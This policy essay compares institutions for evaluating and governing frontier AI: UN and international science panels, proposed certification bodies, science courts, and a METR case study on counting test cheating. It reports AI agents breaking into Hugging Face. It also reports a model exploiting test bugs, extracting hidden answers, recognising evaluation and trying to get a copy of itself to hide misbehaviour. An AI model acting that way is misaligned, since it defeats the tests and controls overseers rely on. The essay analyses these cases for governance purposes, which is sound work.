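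The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, points out (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). Her firm sells audits of this kind and would benefit from formal qualifications, but she is right that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. OpenAI's four agreements and Anthropic's arrangement with METR already differ a great deal, and both companies can say they are meeting their commitments under the accord.

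Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and according to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

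Amodei has since included embedded evaluators among five elements he wants in AI legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, supports the idea but doubts that tests and audits would have any force. A modest law could help without giving evaluators a veto. It could guarantee them access, let them publish on terms the company doesn't set, and require the company to answer an unfavourable report in public before releasing the model.

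## International science panels and proposed certification bodies for AI

Most countries have no frontier AI developer for an evaluator to work inside, and no institute able to test the leading models. Even many advanced economies lack the expertise, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the United Nations created in 2025. Governments in these countries have to rely on what others find. International panels already summarise the evidence for them, and researchers have proposed international bodies that would do more, from reading developers' answers to inspecting data centres and certifying whole countries.

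### The climate panel's rule

In 2024, UN advisers called for an AI panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), as The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reports. Volunteer scientists review published research for the IPCC, which does no climate research of its own. Their assessments should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so many of their findings are conditional. In 2021, for example, the IPCC estimated that people could emit about 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. It did not tell governments whether to accept those odds or how to divide the emissions between countries.

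Governments approve the summary of each major report line by line. Their delegates meet the authors, usually for about a week, and go through every sentence until nobody objects to it. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the longer chapters, which governments accept as a whole without rewriting.

A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later. But governments can remove accurate statements they dislike. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates cut graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income, which had implications for which countries should do more. The material stayed in the longer report, which far fewer people read.

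### Two AI panels, one scientist

Neither of the two main international assessments of AI gives governments this power over the text. The older one, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a member of the EU's scientific panel, chairs it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has provided its secretariat. The second full edition came out in February 2026. At a session that month with Singapore's digital minister and others, Bengio named the rise of autonomous agents as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). He said this was because agents can run for long periods, use login credentials and interact with one another.

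| | Subject | Who chooses the experts | Who approves the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Climate science, impacts and responses | Governments nominate authors; elected scientists select them | Governments, line by line for the summary |
| International AI Safety Report | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | The chair leads a writing team; governments nominate an advisory panel | The chair and the writers |
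| UN scientific panel | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military | The Secretary-General recommends members; the General Assembly appoints them | The panel's members, by broad consensus |

Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the UN panel's 40 seats. The General Assembly appointed the members for three years in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). AP (2026) reports that she also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection was not transparent. Ukraine abstained because it objected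 to the Russian member.

These objections did not stop the panel, and two Americans serve on it. A government that dislikes its findings can ignore or criticise them, but it can't block a sentence of them. The UN can't either, at least formally, because its staff support the panel without directing the science and the findings need no UN approval.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and the panel's first report repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report. Governments should therefore not count the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. When Codex members argued over ractopamine, supporters of the limits made a similar mistake by counting three reviews from one committee as independent.

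### What the UN panel has published

The UN panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Ressa said the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel's members reviewed existing research and did not test models themselves.

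The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence of cases where they already do not. It also reported that nobody yet knows whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will raise productivity across whole economies, or how much AI increases the risk of a deliberate pandemic. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, but found little evidence of how well they work.

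The report has its own without-prejudice clause, under which information about states' actions and decisions does not affect any member state's position. Such a clause in the seabed treaty protects states from a finding with legal force. The AI panel's findings have none, so the report's clause matters much less.

On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The brief identifies three conditions for losing control of an AI system, all of which were present in July: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can control more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control,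 but it warned against treating uncertainty about one as evidence of safety.

That is careful reasoning from a single case. The press release's claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" is less careful, because the panel also found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. Better use of ordinary safeguards might have prevented much of the damage.

The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

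UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that the panel's subject allows such a clean division, because deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk already involves political assumptions. He also argues that the panel shares the UN's long-standing assumption that poorer countries need to adopt AI quickly. His criticism has some merit, since the preliminary report calls a UN-based forum "one promising option" for continuing talks between developers, governments and scientists, which comes close to recommending the panel's own parent organisation. But it applies much less to the panel's narrower factual findings, such as its estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has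 15%.

Governments have since divided over the UN's wider role. The United States and the EU objected to a draft resolution on AI governance, but a General Assembly committee approved it on 25 November, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russia proposed the draft, which supports the work of the panel and the Global Dialogue, as РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports. European countries had voted for the panel in February, so their opposition in November doesn't show that they had lost confidence in its science.

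### Certifying countries instead of models

Proposals for stronger bodies differ mainly in whether the body would check a country's laws, a company's data centres, the world's supply of AI chips, or a developer's account of who can stop a release.

| Proposed body | What it would find | Who would decide | What a dissenting state could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | Whether a country regulates AI to an agreed standard | National regulators, on models; other states, on trade | Go without a certificate and lose export markets |
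| International AI Agency | Whether companies and data centres follow agreed safeguards | National regulators, on training and release; states that export chips, on supply | Stay out and lose access to advanced chips |
| Coalition to prevent superintelligence | Whether anyone is training a model above a fixed limit | The member governments, which ban such training in advance | Refuse to join and face pressure from members |
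| Independent body on developers' answers | Whether a developer has said, in a form others can check, who can stop its systems | The developer | Ignore it, since states are not parties |

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed the first of these bodies, an International AI Organization, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). States would agree on minimum standards for regulating AI, and the organization would check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. It would certify countries, not companies or models. A certified country's regulator would still decide whether a particular model could be sold.

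Other states would enforce certification by banning imports of goods made with the help of AI if they came from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell specialised chips to uncertified countries. Certification could require a country to apply both rules itself, so each newly certified country would add to the pressure on the uncertified ones.

Civil aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines. The United States separately checks foreign regulators against the agency's standards, and airlines from countries that fall short can't add new routes to American airports. An airline can therefore lose business because of its government's failings, even if its aircraft are safe.

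Certifying countries rather than models keeps foreign inspectors away from the models, which should make certification easier for governments to accept. But good laws don't guarantee safe models, and the trade penalty applies whatever the model's risk. If a carmaker in an uncertified country used a harmless AI model to design its brakes, certified countries might have to refuse its cars. The exporting country could also challenge such a ban at the WTO. The WTO's food rules recognise Codex as a source of standards, but the proposed AI organisation has no such recognition.

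A bigger difficulty is that the United States might not qualify. Trump's June order disclaims any authority to license AI models, so a standard that required licensing would exclude the country with most of the leading developers. Few governments would then ban American goods. If the standard were weak enough for the United States to pass, the certificate would be worth much less.

### An IAEA for AI

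The idea of an AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate spread in mid-2023, with support from the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, among others. The UN's advisers discussed it in their report the following year, in a section headed "An international AI agency?", according to the UN's published contents list. They gave more prominence to a scientific panel.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains one of the most detailed proposals, an International AI Agency that would write safeguards for training and testing advanced models, monitor whether companies and their data centres follow them, and help more countries benefit from AI. National regulators would review the largest training runs before they begin and could eventually decide which models may be released. Belfield's agency would check individual projects as well as countries,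 while Trager's organisation would mostly check countries, a difference Belfield describes as one of degree.

He would enforce the system through a separate Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar countries without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced chips. A certificate would therefore have a more direct effect than the real IAEA's findings, which go to a board of governments for judgement. The people judging a country's regulations would then face much the same pressure as the EU's certifiers, whose decisions can keep a product off the market.

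The agency could begin monitoring with little intrusion by comparing what companies had promised with what they published. Later, it might check individual chips remotely. An auditor would send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. It might also be busy answering customers' questions. The auditor would learn only that the chip was in use, so inspectors could use the check only to decide where to investigate.

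Belfield replies to three objections. The first is that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI the way they agreed about those of nuclear weapons in 1957. He expects tests of new models to supply the missing evidence. The second is that inspectors can count uranium but not software. Belfield answers that training requires huge data centres and scarce chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. The third is that the IAEA has failed. He replies that it has been very successful according to most assessments, and that its safeguards began modestly and grew over decades.

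The second reply is the strongest, but it depends on dangerous models continuing to need enormous computing power. Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made such models easier to build. Events have weakened the first reply. Britain's tests have produced plenty of evidence since 2024, and the American government has accepted much of the concern about cyberattacks while firmly rejecting international authority over AI.

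### Verification for a ban

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence. Technical staff would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The treaty itself would ban the largest training runs, so the staff would look for breaches rather than assess whether a given model was safe.

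MIRI's draft would prohibit training with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of Illinois's. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take nine times as many operations as the draft allows, but still fall just below the EU's threshold.

Inspectors can count operations without deciding how dangerous a model is, which is an advantage over a capability test. But the draft treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify. Experts would need considerable judgement to decide whether a new training method falls into that category, and their finding would in effect decide whether a scientist could continue working on it.

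A country that stayed out could lose access to chips and face further action from members, since one secret project could defeat the purpose of the treaty. The ban would therefore need far more agreement than a certificate does. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a ban does not yet exist.

### A body that reads answers

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much weaker body. It would ask each developer who inside the company can stop a system, who outside can check that decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A satisfactory answer would need a named person, a date and a number that someone else could measure. Someone would also need to have used or tested the power to stop the system, or the developer would have to admit that nobody had.

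If a company replied that its safety team "has robust authority to pause deployment", the body would publish this as a non-answer because the company named nobody and gave no date. The reply would pass if the company named its head of safety, said she had held the power since 1 March, reported that she had changed three of forty decisions, and admitted that she had never stopped a release.

The body would have five to seven members, and no developer or fund under judgement could hold a seat. No contributor could supply more than 20% of its funding. It would publish its first judgements within eight weeks of the deadline, print each company's response unchanged, and close after two years if nobody took part. It would not inspect models or certify their safety, and it could not stop a release, only show publicly that a developer had gone ahead without an answer.

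One of its models is Lagrådet, a Swedish council of senior judges that gives a public opinion on bills before parliament votes. The government can ignore the opinion, but everyone can see when it does. Another is the Trial of the Pyx, in which goldsmiths test Britain's new coins. That comparison is weaker because the goldsmiths weigh the coins themselves, while the AI body would read what developers wrote and might not discover that the head of safety never had real power.

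As a partial remedy, Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish how long each system took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. The July incident shows why the review time matters. Engineers at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

Later stages of the plan would give an outside supervisor a contractual power to stop certain actions, and would eventually put oversight into law. The body itself would not need a treaty or a government's consent, so it is the easiest of these proposals to start. Three of the paper's authors work on tools for reviewing decisions and could benefit if companies adopted the plan. Even so, publishing the answers would be a small burden on developers and would reveal almost nothing about their models.

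### The American and Chinese dialogue

Any institution that depends on controlling chips or training runs needs the United States and China to take part, because together they have 90% of the computing power the UN panel counted. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. The Chinese government calls the dialogue the China–US AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

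The arrangement announced in September provides for communication through an incident channel and a series of talks. It does not oblige the two governments to test models together or accept the same results. The channel could still be useful preparation, because the governments would have to work out which events were serious enough to report.

Researchers from China and elsewhere have proposed going further. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, proposes that countries coordinate safety tests so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it, and that they jointly check whether developers keep their commitments. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, the nominee to chair the EU's scientific panel, led the group that published it. Contributors came from Alibaba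 Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and European research groups.

They also assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report suggests that Chinese and Western specialists could agree on much of a shared testing method if their governments let them, though it does not represent any government's position.

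### Secrecy, consent and speed

Model weights are easy to copy once someone has access to them, so a government might reasonably fear that international inspectors would pass them to a rival. Designers of these bodies can reduce that danger by having inspectors examine regulations or chip use instead of the weights, but this limits what the inspectors can establish. Records of chip use could show that a company trained a very large model, but someone would have to run the model to find out whether it can break into a hospital network.

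Inspectors could test a model on the developer's premises and take away only the results. Britain's AI Security Institute and METR have already tested models without owning the weights. Belfield thinks international inspections would still need pilot projects to make sure they didn't leak information, which seems right. A government might accept inspectors from an ally long before it accepted inspectors from a rival.

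State consent is harder to obtain. An agency whose power comes from withholding chips needs the support of the countries that control them, above all the United States, which voted against even a panel with no powers. Supporters reply that a group of willing countries could start alone and attract others with trade and shared benefits. This may work for medium-sized countries that want chips or export markets, but it is less likely to persuade the United States, which already has three-quarters of the computing power. For now, certification would depend on the United States changing its policy.

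Slow assessments are a problem even for bodies that don't need anyone's permission. The IPCC's last full cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. The UN panel cites research suggesting that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports.

To keep up, the panel publishes shorter briefs as events happen. Its brief on the Hugging Face attack appeared about ten weeks afterwards, which is fast for an international body, although OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Line-by-line approval by governments would almost certainly have taken longer. But by forgoing that approval, the panel gave up the IPCC's main advantage. No government has endorsed the brief's findings, so any government can reject them without contradicting itself. That was probably the right choice for a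 technology that changes this quickly. Governments could still approve a short summary of the annual report and let the panel publish its briefs without their approval.

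## What the cases share and where they differ

The UN's AI panel can publish without governments' approval, and governments can ignore what it publishes. Other technical bodies have more legal force, but they often work more slowly or let someone block them. The table compares the nine cases. Several rows cover more than one body, so the entries describe only the usual arrangement.

| Case | What it finds | Who can start or block a review | Lawyers' part | Legal effect of the finding | Who decides | How to challenge it |
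|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed commission | How far a state's shelf extends | The coastal state starts; a rival claimant can block | None on the panel; the UN's chief lawyer can advise | Limits based on it become final and binding | The coastal state; neighbours or courts for boundaries | New or revised submission; no appeal |
| Weapons inspectors | Signs of a nuclear test, missing nuclear material, use of chemical weapons and, in Syria, who used them | Inspectors or governments start; a state can refuse access | Governments make most legal judgements | It can lead to a vote on violations | Boards and conferences of governments; the Security Council | Written objections, then votes |
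| Food and whaling scientists | A safe dose; a catch that won't deplete the stock | Governments set the agenda | None in the science; judges hear later disputes | None until governments adopt it; a Codex standard then helps in WTO cases | Governments | New data; international courts and WTO panels |
| OpenAI–Microsoft panel | Whether OpenAI had reached AGI | OpenAI alone, by declaring it | Not public | Some payments and rights would have ended | Nobody; the contract applied automatically | Not public |
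| British and American institutes | What a model does in tests | The institute starts; a developer can withhold an unreleased model | No set role | None | The developer; sometimes the US government | No set procedure |
| EU scientific panel | Whether a model may pose a serious risk | Panel members, by majority vote | The Commission handles the law | The AI Office must consider an alert | The Commission | Developers contest the later decision, if necessary in court |
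| Licensed verifiers | Whether a developer meets a standard or follows its own plan | Usually the developer, which hires the verifier | Courts and attorneys general, in some schemes | From none to a condition of sale | Developer, court or agency, depending on the scheme | In court, or by a complaint about the auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | How a company's models and safeguards behave | The company, which sets the scope | Company lawyers may review drafts | None | The company | Replies and redactions; no appeal |
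| International AI panels | What published research shows about AI | The panel, within its mandate | No set role | None | Each government | Public criticism |

Many reviews happen only if the party under review wants one. Voluntary review works for seabed limits because a coastal state needs the commission's recommendations to make its limits final. A developer that can already release its model has less to gain from an outside test. Voluntary schemes would attract more developers if taking a test brought a legal benefit, whatever the result.

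When a finding has automatic consequences, the question it answers must be precise. The seabed treaty supplies a formula, and the EU counts arithmetic operations, but OpenAI and Microsoft published no comparable measure for AGI.

Bodies whose findings have no legal effect can publish faster. But a report that imposes no penalty can still draw the body that wrote it into politics, as the IAEA's reporting on Iran did. Panels without lawyers also still have to interpret the law. Geologists have to interpret the term "submarine ridge", and the EU's scientists have to decide whether a model meets a statute's conditions for "systemic risk".

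### A court for scientific facts

All nine arrangements assume that experts can establish the facts and leave the decision to someone else. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed the purest version of this idea in 1967. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces his proposal to a concern about "mixed decisions", in which a government must act on both unsettled science and moral or political questions. Kantrowitz distrusted ordinary advisory committees because their members had often already made up their minds. He wanted an institution that dealt only with the scientific part of a dispute, kept its judges separate from the advocates, and published its results.

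In 1976 a White House task force under Kantrowitz turned this into a procedure that journalists called the "science court". Each side would list the factual claims behind its position. Claims that the other side accepted would go into the final statement. Experts would then question each other about the disputed claims in front of scientists from neighbouring fields, who could rule on each claim or report that nobody yet knew the answer. *Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 1977) explained that the court would make no recommendations and that its conclusions would stand only until new evidence arose.

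By January 1977, twenty-eight leading scientific organisations had endorsed a trial run of the court, but Barry Casper argued that whoever chooses its questions has already made a value judgement. Abraham Sofaer thought that cross-examination helped ensure a fair hearing but was a bad way to find scientific truth. Other critics feared that officials would treat the rulings as final and ignore their qualifications.

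The full trial never took place. President Carter's administration had other priorities, and an attempt to use the procedure in a dispute over a power line in Minnesota failed because the two sides never agreed to it. Kantrowitz replied that elsewhere the mere prospect of a hearing had brought experts together to discuss routine X-ray screening for breast cancer in women under 50, and that professional societies had then changed their advice.

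### Questions that science can't answer

The physicist Alvin Weinberg had already described a problem for any such court in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). Some factual questions can be stated in scientific terms, but science can't answer them. He called these "trans-scientific".

His best example was the genetic effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the mutation rate in mice. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, 150 millirems, slightly less than the yearly dose regulators then accepted, would raise the rate by half a percent. Scientists would need about eight billion mice to detect a rise that small with 95% confidence.

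Very rare accidents raise a similar difficulty. If engineers calculate that a reactor has a one in ten million chance of a catastrophe each year, someone would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to expect to see one.

Tests of AI models have the same statistical limit. If evaluators give a model 10,000 varied tasks and it never does anything dangerous, they can be 95% confident that its true rate of dangerous behaviour on such tasks is below about 3 in 10,000. If customers then give it 100 million similar tasks a day, that rate would still allow up to about 30,000 dangerous acts a day. Customers' use would in effect be a larger test, but it would begin only after someone had decided to release the model.

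Weinberg also counted predictions of what a particular person will do, and judgements about which research is most valuable, as trans-science. A letter to the same journal, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with ones it can't answer yet. The distinction matters for AI because researchers may eventually learn how to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions, but no experiment will establish how much risk people should accept in return for a useful product.

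Weinberg believed that scientists have a duty to make clear where science ends. He favoured hearings between opposing experts for questions beyond that point, and ordinary politics for questions of value. Some AI evaluators already fulfil the duty he assigned to scientists. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, stated the limits of its test of Claude Mythos Preview.

### Negotiating the boundary

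Kantrowitz and Weinberg both assumed that a line between science and policy exists, even if it is hard to find. In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (1993), Sheila Jasanoff, a professor of science policy and law, compared four American disputes about health risks and argued that experts and officials partly create the line by negotiating with each other.

The procedure closest to a science court dealt with aspartame, an artificial sweetener. Three scientists acted as judges while other scientists gave evidence and asked questions. The judges wanted more tests on whether aspartame caused brain tumours. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) overruled them and approved aspartame for certain uses without waiting for those tests. Jasanoff doubts that the hearing much improved the agency's assessment. But a strict separation of facts from decisions is supposed to protect the FDA's freedom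 to disagree.

A review of sulfites, chemicals that stop food from discolouring, went more smoothly. An expert panel first recommended warning labels. After holding a public meeting with consumer groups, food companies and other scientists, it instead advised the FDA to ban sulfites on some foods, such as salad-bar produce, because labels wouldn't always protect people sensitive to them. The FDA agreed and met no serious opposition. The panel had gone well beyond assessing the facts, since it also considered who deserved protection and at what cost.

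In a third dispute, over ozone in the air, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at first told its scientific advisers that the meaning of "adverse health effect" was a matter of policy. This led to a lawsuit and criticism from scientists. In the next review, the EPA let its advisers discuss the definition and won their support for its approach. Jasanoff acknowledges that the EPA's risk estimates had also improved by then, so negotiation doesn't fully explain the advisers' support.

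The EPA had the opposite problem with Alar, a chemical that regulates plant growth. Its staff thought Alar posed a significant cancer risk, but its scientific advisers found the animal studies too flawed to use. Their judgement of the studies in effect ruled out immediate action, and so decided policy. The manufacturer's later tests apparently confirmed that Alar caused cancer.

Jasanoff's earlier *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* (1987) examined the labels people use in these disputes. Whoever gets a question classed as "risk assessment" or "risk management" also affects who has the right to answer it. Similarly, a legislature could give evaluators the right to set an AI capability threshold by calling it "technical."

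She thought the two jobs should stay separate and that scientists need their own institution, partly because their approval carries less weight if they look like politicians. She still rejected the stricter idea that each side can keep to its own kind of question. Four cases are too few to prove that negotiation always works better, but they show how easily one definition or standard of evidence can affect the outcome.

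### The defenders' reply

Allan Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, called the objection a red herring. He had served on the White House task force, and he and Kantrowitz had since held small trials at universities. Keeping policy out of the factual questions caused no serious trouble in any of them. In the case of Love Canal, a polluted neighbourhood in New York State, whether leaking chemicals had made people ill was a separate question from what the government should do for the residents. Mazur accepted that values influence all research, but he thought they caused trouble only when they divided the two sides.

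For one trial, he asked two scientists who believed that power lines were a health hazard to list their factual claims. Their opponents called the claims vague and untestable. The two scientists rewrote the list, and their opponents generally found it much better. The sides had argued for three years with almost no direct contact, and they disagreed about less than they had thought.

The claims still in dispute at the end of these trials were always ones that existing data couldn't settle. Mazur concluded that the science court needed only a referee, rather than judges, to help the two sides list where they agreed and disagreed. He also noticed that the side losing the policy fight always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be pushed into one. A developer already free to release its model is in the same position as the winning side.

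These results are encouraging, but they come from university seminars where findings had no legal consequences. They also support Jasanoff more than Mazur admits. The two sides in the power-line trial reached agreement by negotiating the wording, and Mazur described his revised procedure as mediation. The claims he left unresolved resemble Weinberg's trans-scientific questions, and an official may still have to act before anyone can settle them.

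The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk would keep the public argument between experts but drop Kantrowitz's separation of facts from values. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she proposes that randomly chosen citizens hear both sides and choose a policy. She thinks hiding disagreement can damage trust. American health officials unanimously advised against masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and many people didn't believe them when they reversed that advice in April 2020. Her jury would be too slow to consider every new AI model, but it could help decide what a capability threshold should measure.

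Once someone has defined the terms of a factual question, experts can often answer it without deciding policy. Choosing those terms is harder to separate from policy, and the choice can determine the answer.

### One model, three results

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Task length here means the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

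METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its early submissions to learn about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column shows the effect of a hypothetical law requiring a licence to release any model with a time horizon above 40 hours.

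| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Licence needed above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Not at all; it drops those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rule for counting cheating can change a model's measured success rate, even when its behavior stays the same. A model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 50 hours. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three. If evaluators count cheating as failure, its success rate is 40%, and its time horizon is probably below 50 hours. If they drop the three attempts with cheating, the rate is four out of seven, or 57%. If they count cheating as success, the rate is 70%.

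METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts left it without data on several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the spread among the figures to a scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and more than 3,000 in boots.

The law would also need a rule about uncertainty. If it required a licence only when the whole confidence interval was above 40 hours, the 71-hour result wouldn't trigger the requirement, because its interval starts at 13 hours. If it required one when any part of the interval reached 40 hours, even the 11.3-hour result would trigger it.

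A science court could still have been useful here, because OpenAI and a critic could probably have agreed on what the model did in most attempts and what score each counting rule produces. They would then have had to decide whether cheating demonstrates the ability the law is concerned with. If the law is about automating long software projects, a model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, but the cheating may be the most important evidence if the law is about agents that get around restrictions.

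Although the scores were unreliable, METR used other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It also did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research. This broader judgement is probably more useful to an official than any of the three numbers, but it would be harder to write into a law as a threshold.

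### Who sets the counting rule, and when

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. A law could adopt that method, which experts chose before they saw this model's results. METR would then strongly influence who needs a licence, and it could change the law's effect by revising its method.

Counting cheating as failure would also give a developer that wanted to stay below 40 hours less reason to train the cheating out, because a model that cheats instead of solving a task honestly gets a lower time horizon. Counting cheating as success removes that incentive, but then a model could exceed the threshold because it was good at breaking tests rather than at doing long tasks.

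A legislature would have the most authority to choose between these rules, but it couldn't foresee every new way to cheat and would be slow to correct a mistake. A sensible division would have the legislature state which danger the threshold is meant to catch, and a regulator set the counting rule after public consultation. METR and other evaluators could advise on the rule. The developer could comment too but shouldn't choose the rule, since it would know which one was likely to let it avoid needing a licence.

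The regulator should publish the rule before testing begins and apply any changes only to later models. Once the results are known, everyone can see who gains from each rule, so even a well-reasoned choice will look like an attempt to reach a particular outcome. Evaluators should still report the scores under the other rules, so readers can see how much the outcome depends on the official one.

The law also needs a default for when evaluators can't get a reliable measurement. Given METR's finding, OpenAI could release the model if the government had to prove that it exceeds 40 hours, but not if OpenAI had to prove that it falls below 40 hours. Legislators should decide who has the burden of proof, as EU legislators did, because the choice is about who should bear the risk of being wrong.

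### Where the older cases fail as guides

A state can rely on an old survey of the seabed because the sediment will be about as thick in ten years as it is today, but a developer can change a model the week after a test. Evaluators can respond by attaching conditions to their findings. METR had found that small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain risks, including a model automating AI research. In its report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended this conclusion because it believed that nothing critical to those risks had changed in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could do in its environment. Such conditions save evaluators from starting again with every update, but evaluators usually have to rely on the developer to tell them what changed.

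Better software can let the same AI model do things it couldn't do before, whereas better sonar gives a more accurate picture of the seabed without changing it. METR thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. A certificate should therefore list the tools, instructions and computing budget that the evaluators used, though it would give little information about what happens when a customer connects the model to better tools.

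Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Weapons inspection is a closer comparison here than geology, because governments also hide things. But inspectors can check a government's account against satellite images, soil samples and defectors' testimony. AI evaluators have fewer such sources, and the developer controls most of them.

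METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such obvious misbehaviour. But it said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators can't use a traditional pre-release test to determine whether such a model is safer or just better at hiding its misbehaviour, and that they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

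Evaluators may not be free to report what they find, either. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In contrast, a coastal state can keep its survey data secret but has no right to stop the seabed commission from reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

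AI evaluators have one advantage over the older bodies, which is that a second team can repeat a disputed test years later. Nobody can repeat a chemical attack to check what happened, and much of the evidence of a nuclear test decays within months. But a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that evaluators tested, along with the tools and instructions they used. A law that gives findings legal effect should require developers to do this. By the time a test is repeated, however, most customers would probably be using a newer model.
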